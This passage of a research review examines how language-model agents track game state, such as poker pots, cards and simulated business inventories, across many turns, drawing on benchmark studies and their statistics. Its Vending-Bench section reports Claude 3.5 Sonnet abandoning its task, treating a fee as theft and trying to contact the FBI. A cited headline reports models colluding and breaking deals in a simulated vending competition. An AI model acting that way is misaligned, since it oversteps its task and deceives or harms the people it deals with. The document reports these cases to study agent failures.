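| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not usable | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the phrase search. When a model compares options, its output mentions several actions, and the last one mentioned is often not the one it chooses. DeepSeek-Reasoner returned its reasoning in a separate field, so the phrase search had almost no text to process.

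The Flash-Lite comparison is the cleanest because both of its rates fit the step-by-step player's 441 decisions. Haiku's two rates seem to describe different sets of replies. The margin of error on its labelled-line rate is too narrow for the step-by-step player's 387 decisions, but fits the 1,928 readable replies of a separate run. The difference between Haiku's two rates is still far too large to result only from this mismatch.

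In that separate run, all four players had to write four labelled lines before acting:

- EQUITY, the model's estimate of its chance of winning, from 0 to 1
- POT_ODDS, the chance of winning it would need to break even on a call
- RULE, which told it to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call
- DECISION, the action it chose

Wang estimated the true equity by dealing out the remaining cards 500 times and used it to calculate a reference action. Over 150 hands, Haiku's decision matched the reference in 62.1 per cent of the readable replies. In 653 of the 731 mismatches, all four lines were readable. Wang classified 37.8 per cent of those 653 as having wrong inputs, 33.4 per cent as misapplying a rule and 28.8 per cent as borderline.

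A "wrong input" here means an equity estimate more than 0.15 from the simulated value. Equity depends on what the opponents hold, so Haiku can read the pot and its own cards correctly and still make a poor estimate, which is a judgement error. The POT_ODDS line is closer to state tracking, because its correct value follows exactly from two numbers in the prompt. Wang's three categories don't include wrong pot-odds figures, but their rate could be calculated from the same logs.

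Misapplying a rule is a different kind of failure. In one example, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated a rule that required a raise, and then called because of the hand's "marginal strength". In 99.5 per cent of the 218 cases like this, it chose a more cautious action than the rule required. When Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, such cases fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner seldom misapplied the rule. This mistake made up 8.4 per cent of its errors, while 51.5 per cent involved a poor equity estimate.

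Wang used the simulated equity both to select the 731 decisions and to identify the wrong inputs. Wang argues that the breakdown holds even if the reference action is wrong, because it compares the model's own statements with one another, but this is true of the misapplied rules and not of the wrong inputs. With 500 deals, the simulated equity has a margin of error of up to 0.044, nearly as wide as the rule's 0.05 band for calling, so sampling error will determine some reference actions in close cases.

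A wrong input can appear in a bad decision without having caused it. Of all replies that stated an equity, 31.2 per cent were off by more than 0.15. Among the bad decisions, the figure was 37.8 per cent, which is not much higher. A study that finds misread cards in bad decisions also needs to measure how often they occur in good ones.

### How many hands are enough

If an agent makes an error in a share p of n independent hands, the 95 per cent interval for its true error rate is approximately

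p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For an error rate of 2 per cent on 5,000 hands, the square root is 0.00198, so the interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. On 150 hands, the same rate would mean three errors, and a version of the formula suited to small counts gives an interval from 0.7 to 5.7 per cent. That interval is too wide to distinguish a good agent from a poor one.

Finding no errors in 150 hands is also weak evidence. An agent with a true error rate p gets through 150 hands without an error with probability (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is just under 2 per cent, so a perfect record of that length can't rule out an error rate of about 2 per cent. Dividing three by the number of hands gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

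Comparing two agents takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a change to the prompt has cut an error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, a researcher needs about 2,300 hands with each prompt. Using the same deals for both prompts can reduce this number if the errors tend to fall on the same hands.

Rates per decision and rates per hand are easy to confuse. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of an error at each decision, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a hand of five decisions is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. But errors persist, as the suit mistakes in GTO Wizard's benchmark did. If every error starts at the first decision and lasts through all five, a rate of 1 per cent per decision is also a rate of 1 per cent per hand.

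Persistence also reduces the amount of evidence. Five thousand decisions from 1,000 such hands provide only as much information as 1,000 observations, so the interval around a 1 per cent rate widens from 0.7–1.3 per cent to 0.4–1.6 per cent. Wang's 2,032 decisions with Haiku came from only 150 hands, and the published intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the decisions as independent. Wang gives a similar warning about the study's comparison of prompts. A simple correction is to calculate the interval by resampling whole hands instead of single decisions.

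An evaluation should report how many hands contain an error and how often a decision contains a new error about a fact the agent previously had right. The second figure shows whether an agent keeps making new errors or makes one and repeats it.

### What existing poker tests leave out

In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assembled 11,000 situations from six-player hold'em, 1,000 from before the flop and 10,000 from after it. They used a solver to find the near-optimal action for each. They chose situations in which one action was clearly best and balanced the correct answers among folding, checking, calling and betting. Without this balancing, a model that folded every hand would have scored close to 90 per cent.

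Each situation is a fresh prompt that describes the hand from the beginning. In the printed example, the model holds two kings, and three players have raised to 2, 6.5 and 17.5 chips. The prompt ends by restating the pot, 27 chips, and the two kings. The model must read these facts and choose an action, but it never has to update anything between turns. The score depends only on the action, so a model that misreads its kings as queens and raises anyway gets full marks.

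GPT-4, the best model that Zhuang and colleagues tested without further training, chose the right action 65.5 per cent of the time. In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju tested seven later models on the same situations with a different prompt. The best, GPT-5 mini, scored 59.9 per cent, just ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 27 per cent overall but did better than any other model when calling was right, because it called almost regardless of the situation. Its right and wrong choices therefore don't show whether it had read the cards.

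PokerBench could test derived facts with a small change. In the example, the pot of 27 is the sum of the three raises and the big blind of 1, so a researcher could delete the reminder and ask for the pot. That would test whether a model can reconstruct the state from a complete description, but not whether it can keep the state correct over several turns.

Wang's simulator and the test in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* don't measure updating either, because both print the current state at each decision. Kaggle's format requires the model to work out the pot itself, so it is better for testing updating, provided the researcher also asks the model for the pot.

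Outside poker, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested how well models update a game state in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave four models the rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, in a formal language. In one task, the model received a state and a move for each player and had to write out the next state. In another, it had to work out the starting state from the rules and then give the state after five rounds of moves. An exact program checked the answers. The last column of the table shows the five-round result expected if each step were independent and had the same rate as in the one-step task.

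| Model | Exact state after one step | Exact state after five steps | One-step rate to the fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 59.1% | 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 13.3% | 0.3% |

Every model did worse over five steps, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than it would have if its errors were independent. The others did better than that, probably because the games differ so much in difficulty. If a model tracks an easy game perfectly, it still does so after five steps, and if it fails a hard game at the first step, its accuracy can't fall much further. You therefore can't predict accuracy over a longer run by multiplying per-step accuracy when that figure is an average over different games, or over simple and complicated poker hands.

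Świechowski and colleagues also measured how much of each state was right, by dividing the number of facts shared by the model's answer and the true state by the total number of distinct facts in the two. After five steps of chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.993 on this measure but got the whole position right only 65 per cent of the time. When it got a position wrong, it usually had only a few facts wrong.

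Comparing the two measures can expose a fault in the scoring. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.300 on both. If it had lost track of the game, its failed answers should have earned some credit for the facts that were still right. Equal scores mean that every failed answer earned zero, the score for a reply that the program cannot read. Świechowski and colleagues at one point attribute the low result to the game's complex interactions, but the scores better fit their other observation, that the model repeatedly made bracket errors in this game despite identifying all the relevant facts.

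These games have no hidden cards, and the models received all the moves in one prompt instead of over a conversation. Chess-World-Model also checks every update, but it tests small purpose-built networks, not language-model agents. Tests in which a model keeps a ledger for 100 turns are closer to what an agent must do, but they don't involve a game. A researcher could build a poker version without new theory by revealing recorded hands one action at a time, leaving the pot and stacks out of the prompt, and asking for them in a copy of the conversation at every decision. A second run with the pot and stacks in the prompt would show how many of the errors come from updating the figures and how many from reading them.

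## How a growing transcript leads an agent astray

When an agent reports the wrong pot late in a conversation, the arithmetic may have been too hard, or something earlier in the conversation may have misled it. A researcher can tell these apart by keeping the facts and the question the same and changing only the other text the model reads. The transcript, the accumulated text of the interaction, is the obvious thing to change because it contains the model's earlier replies, including any mistakes.

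### Three versions of the same conversation

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, compared three ways of building the prompt. If uₜ is the user's message at turn t, rₜ the model's reply and sₜ the exact state after that turn, the prompt at turn t is one of these:

- full transcript: (u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, rₜ₋₁, uₜ)
- user messages only: (u₁, u₂, …, uₜ)
- verified state summary: (sₜ₋₁, uₜ), where exact software writes sₜ₋₁

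In poker, the game engine takes the place of the user. In the hand traced earlier, suppose the agent in the small blind missed the big blind's call on the flop and wrote on the turn that the pot was 3,200 instead of 4,800. With the full transcript, the river prompt contains both that error and the engine's record of the call. With user messages only, the prompt keeps the engine's record but drops the error. The engine's messages must then also list the agent's own bets, which would otherwise be lost along with its replies. With a verified state summary, the prompt gives the pot as 4,800, and the agent only has to add the big blind's river bet.

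Comparing the first two versions measures the net effect of keeping the replies. The prompts still differ in length and in where each fact appears, which can affect how well a network uses that fact. The verified summary shortens the prompt, removes the replies and supplies the correct state, so it can show that a remedy works, but not which of the three changes was responsible.

### Short conversations

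The first of Şenol's two studies uses tasks from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025). They took problems that models could solve from a single prompt and revealed the same information over several turns. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies the rates and the target one message at a time.

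Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the task was given in pieces over several turns. When Laban and colleagues listed the same pieces in one prompt, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then build on it.

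Repeating all the earlier user messages at every turn left the premature answers in the transcript and helped only partly. It raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when the model received the original problem all at once.

Şenol removed them. Three models worked through 48 of the maths problems, each spread over four to nine messages. At every turn, the model had to give a final answer or say it needed more information. The table shows the share of problems each model got right at the last turn.

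| Model | Full transcript | User messages only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 |

Llama-4 Scout's difference is five problems and could be due to chance, but the other two models' differences are statistically significant. Across all three models, there were 34 cases in which a model solved a problem only in the version without replies, and 5 in which it did so only with the full transcript. Şenol fixed the whole analysis before collecting the data, so these results are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of test.

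When its own replies were in the prompt, Mistral-7B tended to repeat at the last turn that it needed more information, although by then it had everything. It answered when those replies were left out. The error resembles a missed update more than an arithmetic slip, because the statement had been true at earlier turns.

### Planted errors in a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, much as a poker player tracks the pot by adding each bet. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in the first experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without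 a mistake.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of a perfect record falls to one half after

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. An accuracy of 99 per cent per step would give 69 steps, while a limit of 15 steps corresponds to about 95.5 per cent. But the accuracy was not constant. It fell as the conversation went on, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately from the total it started from, so that an old mistake did not count again as a new one.

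To find out why models make more mistakes as a transcript grows, researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on them. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, including the largest ones. A model trained to continue text plausibly may treat a run of wrong answers as a pattern to continue.

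Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Laban and colleagues found no such protection in two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but their tasks withheld facts at first, which encouraged guessing. In the running-total task, the prompt already contains every fact needed for the answer. A poker prompt with the full betting history likewise contains everything needed to calculate the pot. An agent that recalculates the pot from the bets at each decision should therefore be less affected by its own earlier errors than one that starts from the last figure it wrote.

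In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in 150 real conversations. They used a language model to judge GPT-5.2's replies, and it flagged 104 of 729 (14.3 per cent) for carrying over something unsuitable from an earlier reply, such as a false fact, faulty code or an outdated reading of the request. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again, all 96 problems in the three most common categories disappeared.

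This is good evidence that length alone does not cause these errors, but part of the result is true by definition, because a false fact cannot carry over from a reply that is no longer there. Some of the 96 might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, since its replies vary between attempts.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the general claim as an inequality, which holds on average over tasks:

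P(correct | user messages and own replies) < P(correct | user messages).

Huang and colleagues found that removing all the model's replies from everyday chats modestly reduced quality, because users sometimes refer back to them. A game engine doesn't refer back to an agent's replies, so a poker agent has less to lose, though it would lose any plan it had written down, such as an intention to bluff on the river.

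### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

The conversations in Şenol's first study had at most nine turns. For the second, Şenol built dialogues of 100 turns in which the model keeps track of a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the liquids in laboratory containers or the dates of project milestones. Each message reports events and asks one question. At turn 7, for example, the user might report that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and at turn 8 ask how many crates of that part the warehouse now holds. A program calculates the exact answer to every question.

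Questions in a long dialogue may get harder as the state grows, which would lower accuracy even if the transcript did no harm. Şenol therefore graded the questions on 12 levels and first tested each model on single questions to find which levels were easy, medium and hard for it. Some dialogues stayed at one difficulty, while others changed difficulty at set turns. Each of three models went through 30 dialogues, once with the full transcript and once with a verified state summary.

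| Model | Full transcript, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the summary than with the full transcript. Accuracy with the full transcript also fell in the dialogues that stayed easy, so harder questions do not explain the drop. In those dialogues, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full transcript and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. The summary also cut the prompt at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read) to a few hundred.

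These figures do not show how often the models made new mistakes. A model that overlooks a delivery at turn 7 can give wrong stock figures for the rest of the dialogue even if it handles every later event correctly. Sinha and colleagues' scoring separates old mistakes from new ones, but Şenol's only compares each answer with the correct one.

The experiment also does not show what caused the collapse. The transcript and the number of updates both grew while the model's errors accumulated, and the summary removed all three problems at once. Şenol did not run a version with only user messages in this study, so it is unknown how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies. The first study does not show this either, because its conversations were much shorter and two of its three models were different.

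The three models are also small or old by current standards. Şenol considered a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but it answered even the hardest questions too well to fit the intended range of difficulty. Those were single questions, so the result doesn't show whether Gemma 4 31B could keep a ledger for 100 turns. Testing it on the easy dialogues would still have been informative, since the collapse was clearest there.

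A loss on this scale is unlikely within one poker hand, which usually has perhaps a dozen updates. The risk is higher if the agent's program keeps one conversation going over many hands. Kaggle's prompts grow over 100 hands, but the pot resets to the blinds each hand, so an old mistake about the pot doesn't carry over.

Not every persistent error comes from the transcript. GTO Wizard's prompt, as Provost and colleagues describe it, contains none of the model's earlier reasoning. If that description is complete, a model that got its suits wrong throughout a hand must have misread the same two cards at each decision rather than copied the mistake from its earlier replies.

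### The same facts in one prompt

*TurnFlow*, the test with a simulated user introduced earlier, took 320 cases that models consistently failed over several turns and put all the user's facts and the final question into a single prompt. The models then passed half of the cases. *TurnFlow* also did this with cases that the models had already passed, to check whether the single prompt was a fair version of the task.

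| What the scenario requires | Failures that became passes | Passes that remained passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of facts that change | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Satisfying several constraints together | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Letting a firm rule override a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Rejecting a plan that has outgrown the user's means | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Reopening a decision that no longer makes sense | 1.6% | 13.6% |

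The failures in the first row are the closest to state-tracking errors. In one scenario, a user plans a dinner, later mentions that one guest can eat dairy again and that another is not coming, and finally asks whether a menu suits everyone. Most of these failures came from spreading the facts over a conversation, since the models could handle the same facts in a single prompt. The last row is weak evidence about conversations, because the single prompt also turned most of the passes into failures.

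On a revised set of scenarios, nine models, several of them newer, passed 87 to 96 per cent of the multi-turn cases involving changing facts. Conversations in the original test averaged about nine turns. Current models can therefore usually keep a few facts up to date over a conversation of that length. They averaged only about 25 per cent on rejecting overgrown plans and reopening decisions, where a model often has the facts right but judges them badly.

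The researchers also tried three simple remedies on four models, each of which helped a different model most:

- An instruction to keep track of the user's situation raised Qwen3.6-Plus by 3.6 percentage points.
- A recap that the model wrote in its replies raised OAI-5.5, the paper's label for an OpenAI model, by 7.3 points.
- A check of the answer before scoring raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.7 points.

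No remedy raised the average score over the four models by more than 0.6 points, and the instruction that helped Qwen3.6-Plus lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 4.8 points. The three gains may be due to chance. The researchers describe a subset of 200 scenarios, but the published percentages don't match whole numbers of scenarios out of 200. The smallest groups that would produce those percentages have 47 to 63 scenarios per model, and in groups of that size each gain would come from two to four scenarios.

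The remedies sometimes reinforced the original mistake. In one case, the recap treated the user's plan to sell something as settled, and the model tried to improve the sale instead of asking whether it was necessary. A recap written by the model can preserve a wrong state as easily as a right one. Şenol's summaries came from an exact program, so their success doesn't show that the agent's own notes would work as well.

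### Breakdowns in a simulated business

In a long simulation, one factual mistake can lead to the failure of a whole run. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. Every model had runs that failed, usually starting with a mistake about a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the model assumed that the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine, but the delivery came later in the day. When the attempt failed, the model looked for an explanation other than the goods not having arrived yet.

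Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have solved the problem in its shortest run by checking the inventory again that evening. Instead, it declared the business closed, then treated the continuing daily fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. Each message added to a transcript describing the business as gone, and the model answered later prompts to continue as if that were true. Models rarely recovered, but after hundreds of unproductive messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed the date on an old email, worked out that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock them, and resumed selling.

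Backlund and Petersson argue that filling the context window, which limits how much text the model receives, did not cause the breakdowns. Their agents received at most the last 30,000 tokens. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. However, that low figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and would have filled its window on day 111. The correlation for the other eight is 0.81.

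The higher figure doesn't prove the opposite, because a model that does less each day takes more days both to fill its window and to run into trouble. The timing is better evidence. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window had filled, when the prompt was no longer growing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a smaller one. Prompt length therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, but the models may still have needed early facts that had dropped out of a full window.

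The models in that study are old, and the test has since changed. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competitive version with three models. In the 2025 test, each agent started with $500, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, about $2,200. The rules differ too much to compare the amounts directly, but newer models can evidently run such a business for a year.

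*AutoVend* (2026) is a larger test that gives one agent 20 machines and a shared warehouse. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program that reorders stock by fixed rules. Money is a poor measure of state tracking, though, because either bad prices or a wrong belief about the stock can cause a low balance.

### Why the failure does not show

Sonnet's messages to the FBI were easy to spot. In Şenol's ledgers, the replies gave little sign of trouble. Şenol measured three properties of the replies that don't require knowing the right answer. Consistency is how often several answers to the same prompt agree. Coherence is how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the next, according to a separate language model. Stability is how similar the wording of the several answers is. For GPT-4o-mini with the full transcript, they changed as follows:

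| Measure | Start of the dialogue | End of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. A model that starts from the wrong stock figure can add correctly and reach the same wrong total every time. Similarly, a poker agent that uses a pot of 3,200 instead of the correct 4,800 will calculate its pot odds without contradicting itself, and will give the same wrong answer if asked again.

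Şenol also tried standard statistical alarms, which watch a stream of measurements for a change. None gave an early warning that worked across models. One reason is that a single conversation contains little data, even for a monitor that knows which answers are right. Suppose accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁, and the monitor averages the last W answers from each of m conversations. To detect the drop with probability β, while raising a false alarm with probability α, it needs a drop δ = p₀ − p₁ of at least

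δ = [z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √(mW),

where z is the matching point on the standard normal curve and the answers are independent. Take an accuracy of 0.8, one conversation, a window of 20 turns, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection. The result is

(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.496) / √20 ≈ 0.24.

In a single conversation, accuracy would have to fall by 24 percentage points, from 80 to 56 per cent, before the monitor could reliably detect the change. Combining six conversations lowers the detectable drop to 10 points, and combining 18 lowers it to 5. These figures assume that the monitor checks only once. If it checks at each of 67 turns and divides the same false-alarm allowance among those checks, the detectable drop for one conversation rises to 38 points.

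The formula explains why the alarms performed poorly on Şenol's scheduled changes in difficulty, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. The collapse under the full transcript was larger, but it began at the first turn, so the monitor had no normal period for comparison.

Most of this is unnecessary with a poker engine, which records the correct pot at every decision. A single wrong pot figure in a reply proves an error, so no window or normal period is needed. Checks for duplicate cards and chip totals also work on a single reply. None of these methods catches a wrong fact that the agent never writes down.

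Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, looked for signs of failure inside the model instead. They recorded its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, at the end of each user message. If hₜ is this list of numbers at turn t, the change since the previous turn is vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and the first of their two signals is the cosine of the angle between successive changes:

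κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖).

For the first signal, a value near 1 means that the activations keep moving in the same direction, and a value near −1 means that they have reversed. The second signal measures whether the activations spread out or draw together over the conversation. In three small open models, activations in failed runs reversed more sharply on average and spread out less than in successful ones. These differences appeared before the runs ended, but the difference in the second signal was not significant on airline tasks.

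Liang and colleagues then used the signals to decide when two Qwen3 models should switch to thinking mode during customer-service tasks. Average success rose from 24.1 per cent without thinking to 39.6 per cent. Thinking at every turn reached 35.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from thinking at all rather than from choosing when to think. The 39.6 per cent figure uses the better of the two signals in each of four settings.

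The second trigger switches thinking on when the activations spread out quickly. The earlier analysis had linked this to success, yet the trigger still raised the average to 38.1 per cent. A trigger can therefore improve results without detecting that a run is going wrong. Researchers also can't tell from these signals what has gone wrong, because a customer-service agent can fail by breaking a company rule as easily as by getting a fact wrong. To find out whether a model still has the right pot size, they would have to look for the pot size in the activations.

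## What the model computes, holds and reports

A model that gives the wrong pot size may have been unable to compute the right one, may have taken an older figure from its prompt, or may have held the right figure in its activations and still written another. These explanations predict different mistakes, so it helps to check which kinds of fact the model gets wrong and what values it gives instead.

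### What a network of fixed depth can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text take in a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is, so a model that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps must process any number of updates in a fixed number of layers.

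Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the order of the updates matters. If cards A, B and C lie in a row, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives B, C, A, while reversing the order of the swaps gives C, A, B. Instead of following such swaps one at a time, a network can merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes four rounds for 16 swaps and ten for 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so a long enough list of swaps needs more rounds than any given network has layers.

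Complexity theorists sort such problems by the circuits that can solve them. NC1 covers problems solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the merging of swaps. TC0 covers problems solved by circuits of fixed depth whose components can each count any number of inputs at once. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with showing that transformers can solve only problems in TC0, under standard assumptions about arithmetic precision.

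David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking arbitrary reorderings of five items is as hard as any problem in NC1. If NC1 is larger than TC0, no transformer can do this in a single pass for sequences of reorderings of every length. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because the model reads back each word it writes and makes another pass through all its layers.

Theorists expect NC1 to be larger but were unable to prove it for decades. AI has recently settled many old problems of this kind. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of solutions to 372 open problems, but this separation is not among the three computer science results Fortnow singles out. The separation is best treated as a conjecture, and the argument about poker doesn't depend on it.

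A pot is a sum, and a sum doesn't depend on order. In the notation of the hand traced earlier, each bet is a player's total for the round, so a completed round adds twice its highest total to the pot. With the big blind's bet of 2,400 on the river, the pot is

2 × 800 + 2 × 1,600 + 2 × 0 + 2,400 = 7,200.

Adding a list of numbers is a textbook example of a problem in TC0. Attention comes close to doing it in one step, since equal weights on all the bets give their average, and multiplying by the number of bets gives the sum. Like the sum, the set of cards already seen doesn't depend on order, and no card moves after the deal. On the river, a player's two cards and the five on the board leave 45 unseen.

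The limit therefore doesn't explain wrong pots or misread cards. Even if the order of updates mattered, a transformer could handle a dozen of them, since merging them in pairs takes only four rounds. But the theory describes what some transformer could compute, and a particular model may never have learned to do it.

Rezaee and colleagues tested how well models from 2024 keep track of up to ten updates. In one task, three people stand in a line and pairs of them swap places. The model then has to say whether one person is to the left or right of another. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. The table shows accuracy on 50 sequences, with and without an instruction to write out the reasoning.

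| Model | One swap, answer only | Ten swaps, answer only | Ten swaps, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Writing out the steps raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from chance to 0.84, while GPT-4o did well without doing so. It had no clear effect on the three weaker models at ten swaps, although it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.85 after a single swap.

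This result doesn't confirm the theory, because reorderings of four or fewer items lie within TC0. Llama 3 70B had to track only three people in a line through only ten swaps, so it failed at a task its architecture allows. Similarly, if a poker agent gets the pot right more often when it writes out the bets, that doesn't show that the pot was too hard to compute in one pass.

In *When Context Changes* (2026), Guo, Fang and colleagues report a test that is closer to the hard case. They gave two recent models logs of 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots, such as rotating the contents of four slots in a cycle, and asked what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine more of Opus's replies reaching the length limit. When the prompt gave the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 correctly.

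Guo and colleagues present this as a failure to use current information in place of outdated information, but it is at least as much a failure to follow a long reordering. The models reasoned in writing before answering, so the theory allows a correct answer, but reaching it would have required thousands of dependent steps without an error, and nothing in a poker hand is comparable.

### Old values that compete with the current one

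When a fact changes, its earlier values usually stay in the prompt. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories get in the way of newer ones, and *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts experiments on this effect to language models. The prompt lists updates to 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "tools", in mixed order. Each label receives between 3 and 400 values in turn, and the model must give the last value for each label.

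Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were earlier values of the right label. Telling the model to forget a label's earlier values barely helped, and the errors then clustered around where the instruction appeared. It worked better to add a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant gave them, as if that task were finished. With this exchange in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

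A longer list of updates also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun fixed the list and changed only how many labels the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two labels and below 5 per cent with 46. Prompt length therefore didn't cause that drop, but the experiment doesn't show that old values caused it, because their number didn't change either.

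In a better control, Guo and colleagues kept the prompt the same length and replaced the old values of one variable with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect with the unrelated lines and got worse as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and none was invented.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested how well 39 models recalled the first and the latest value given for a label. Average accuracy was 94 per cent for both when each label had three values, but with 300 values it fell to 25 per cent for the first and 3 per cent for the latest. Among the errors on the latest value, 56.1 per cent were earlier values, 42.5 per cent were missing answers and only 0.2 per cent were values that had never appeared. Wang and Sun, by contrast, found that invented values became common at the heaviest loads.

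Their results for reasoning models may not be reliable. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini both scored 22.0 out of about 188 on the latest value, measured as the area under the accuracy curve. A model that is always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more would get exactly this score. A collapse that sudden and complete in two models may come from the way the test ran. In a test by Guo and colleagues with 256 old values of a single variable, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value in 32.

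Attention offers an explanation. It gives each earlier position a score s and weights the positions in proportion to eˢ. In a simplified one-layer model, Guo and colleagues assume that the network copies a value with a probability equal to its weight. If the current value has score s_c and the k old values have scores s₁ to s_k, then the chance of copying the current one is

P(current) = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_c) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_k)).

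Suppose a model always gives the current value ten times the weight of any single old one. It will then report the current value 91 per cent of the time when there is one old value, 50 per cent when there are ten and 9 per cent when there are 99. The model still holds the current value in all three cases.

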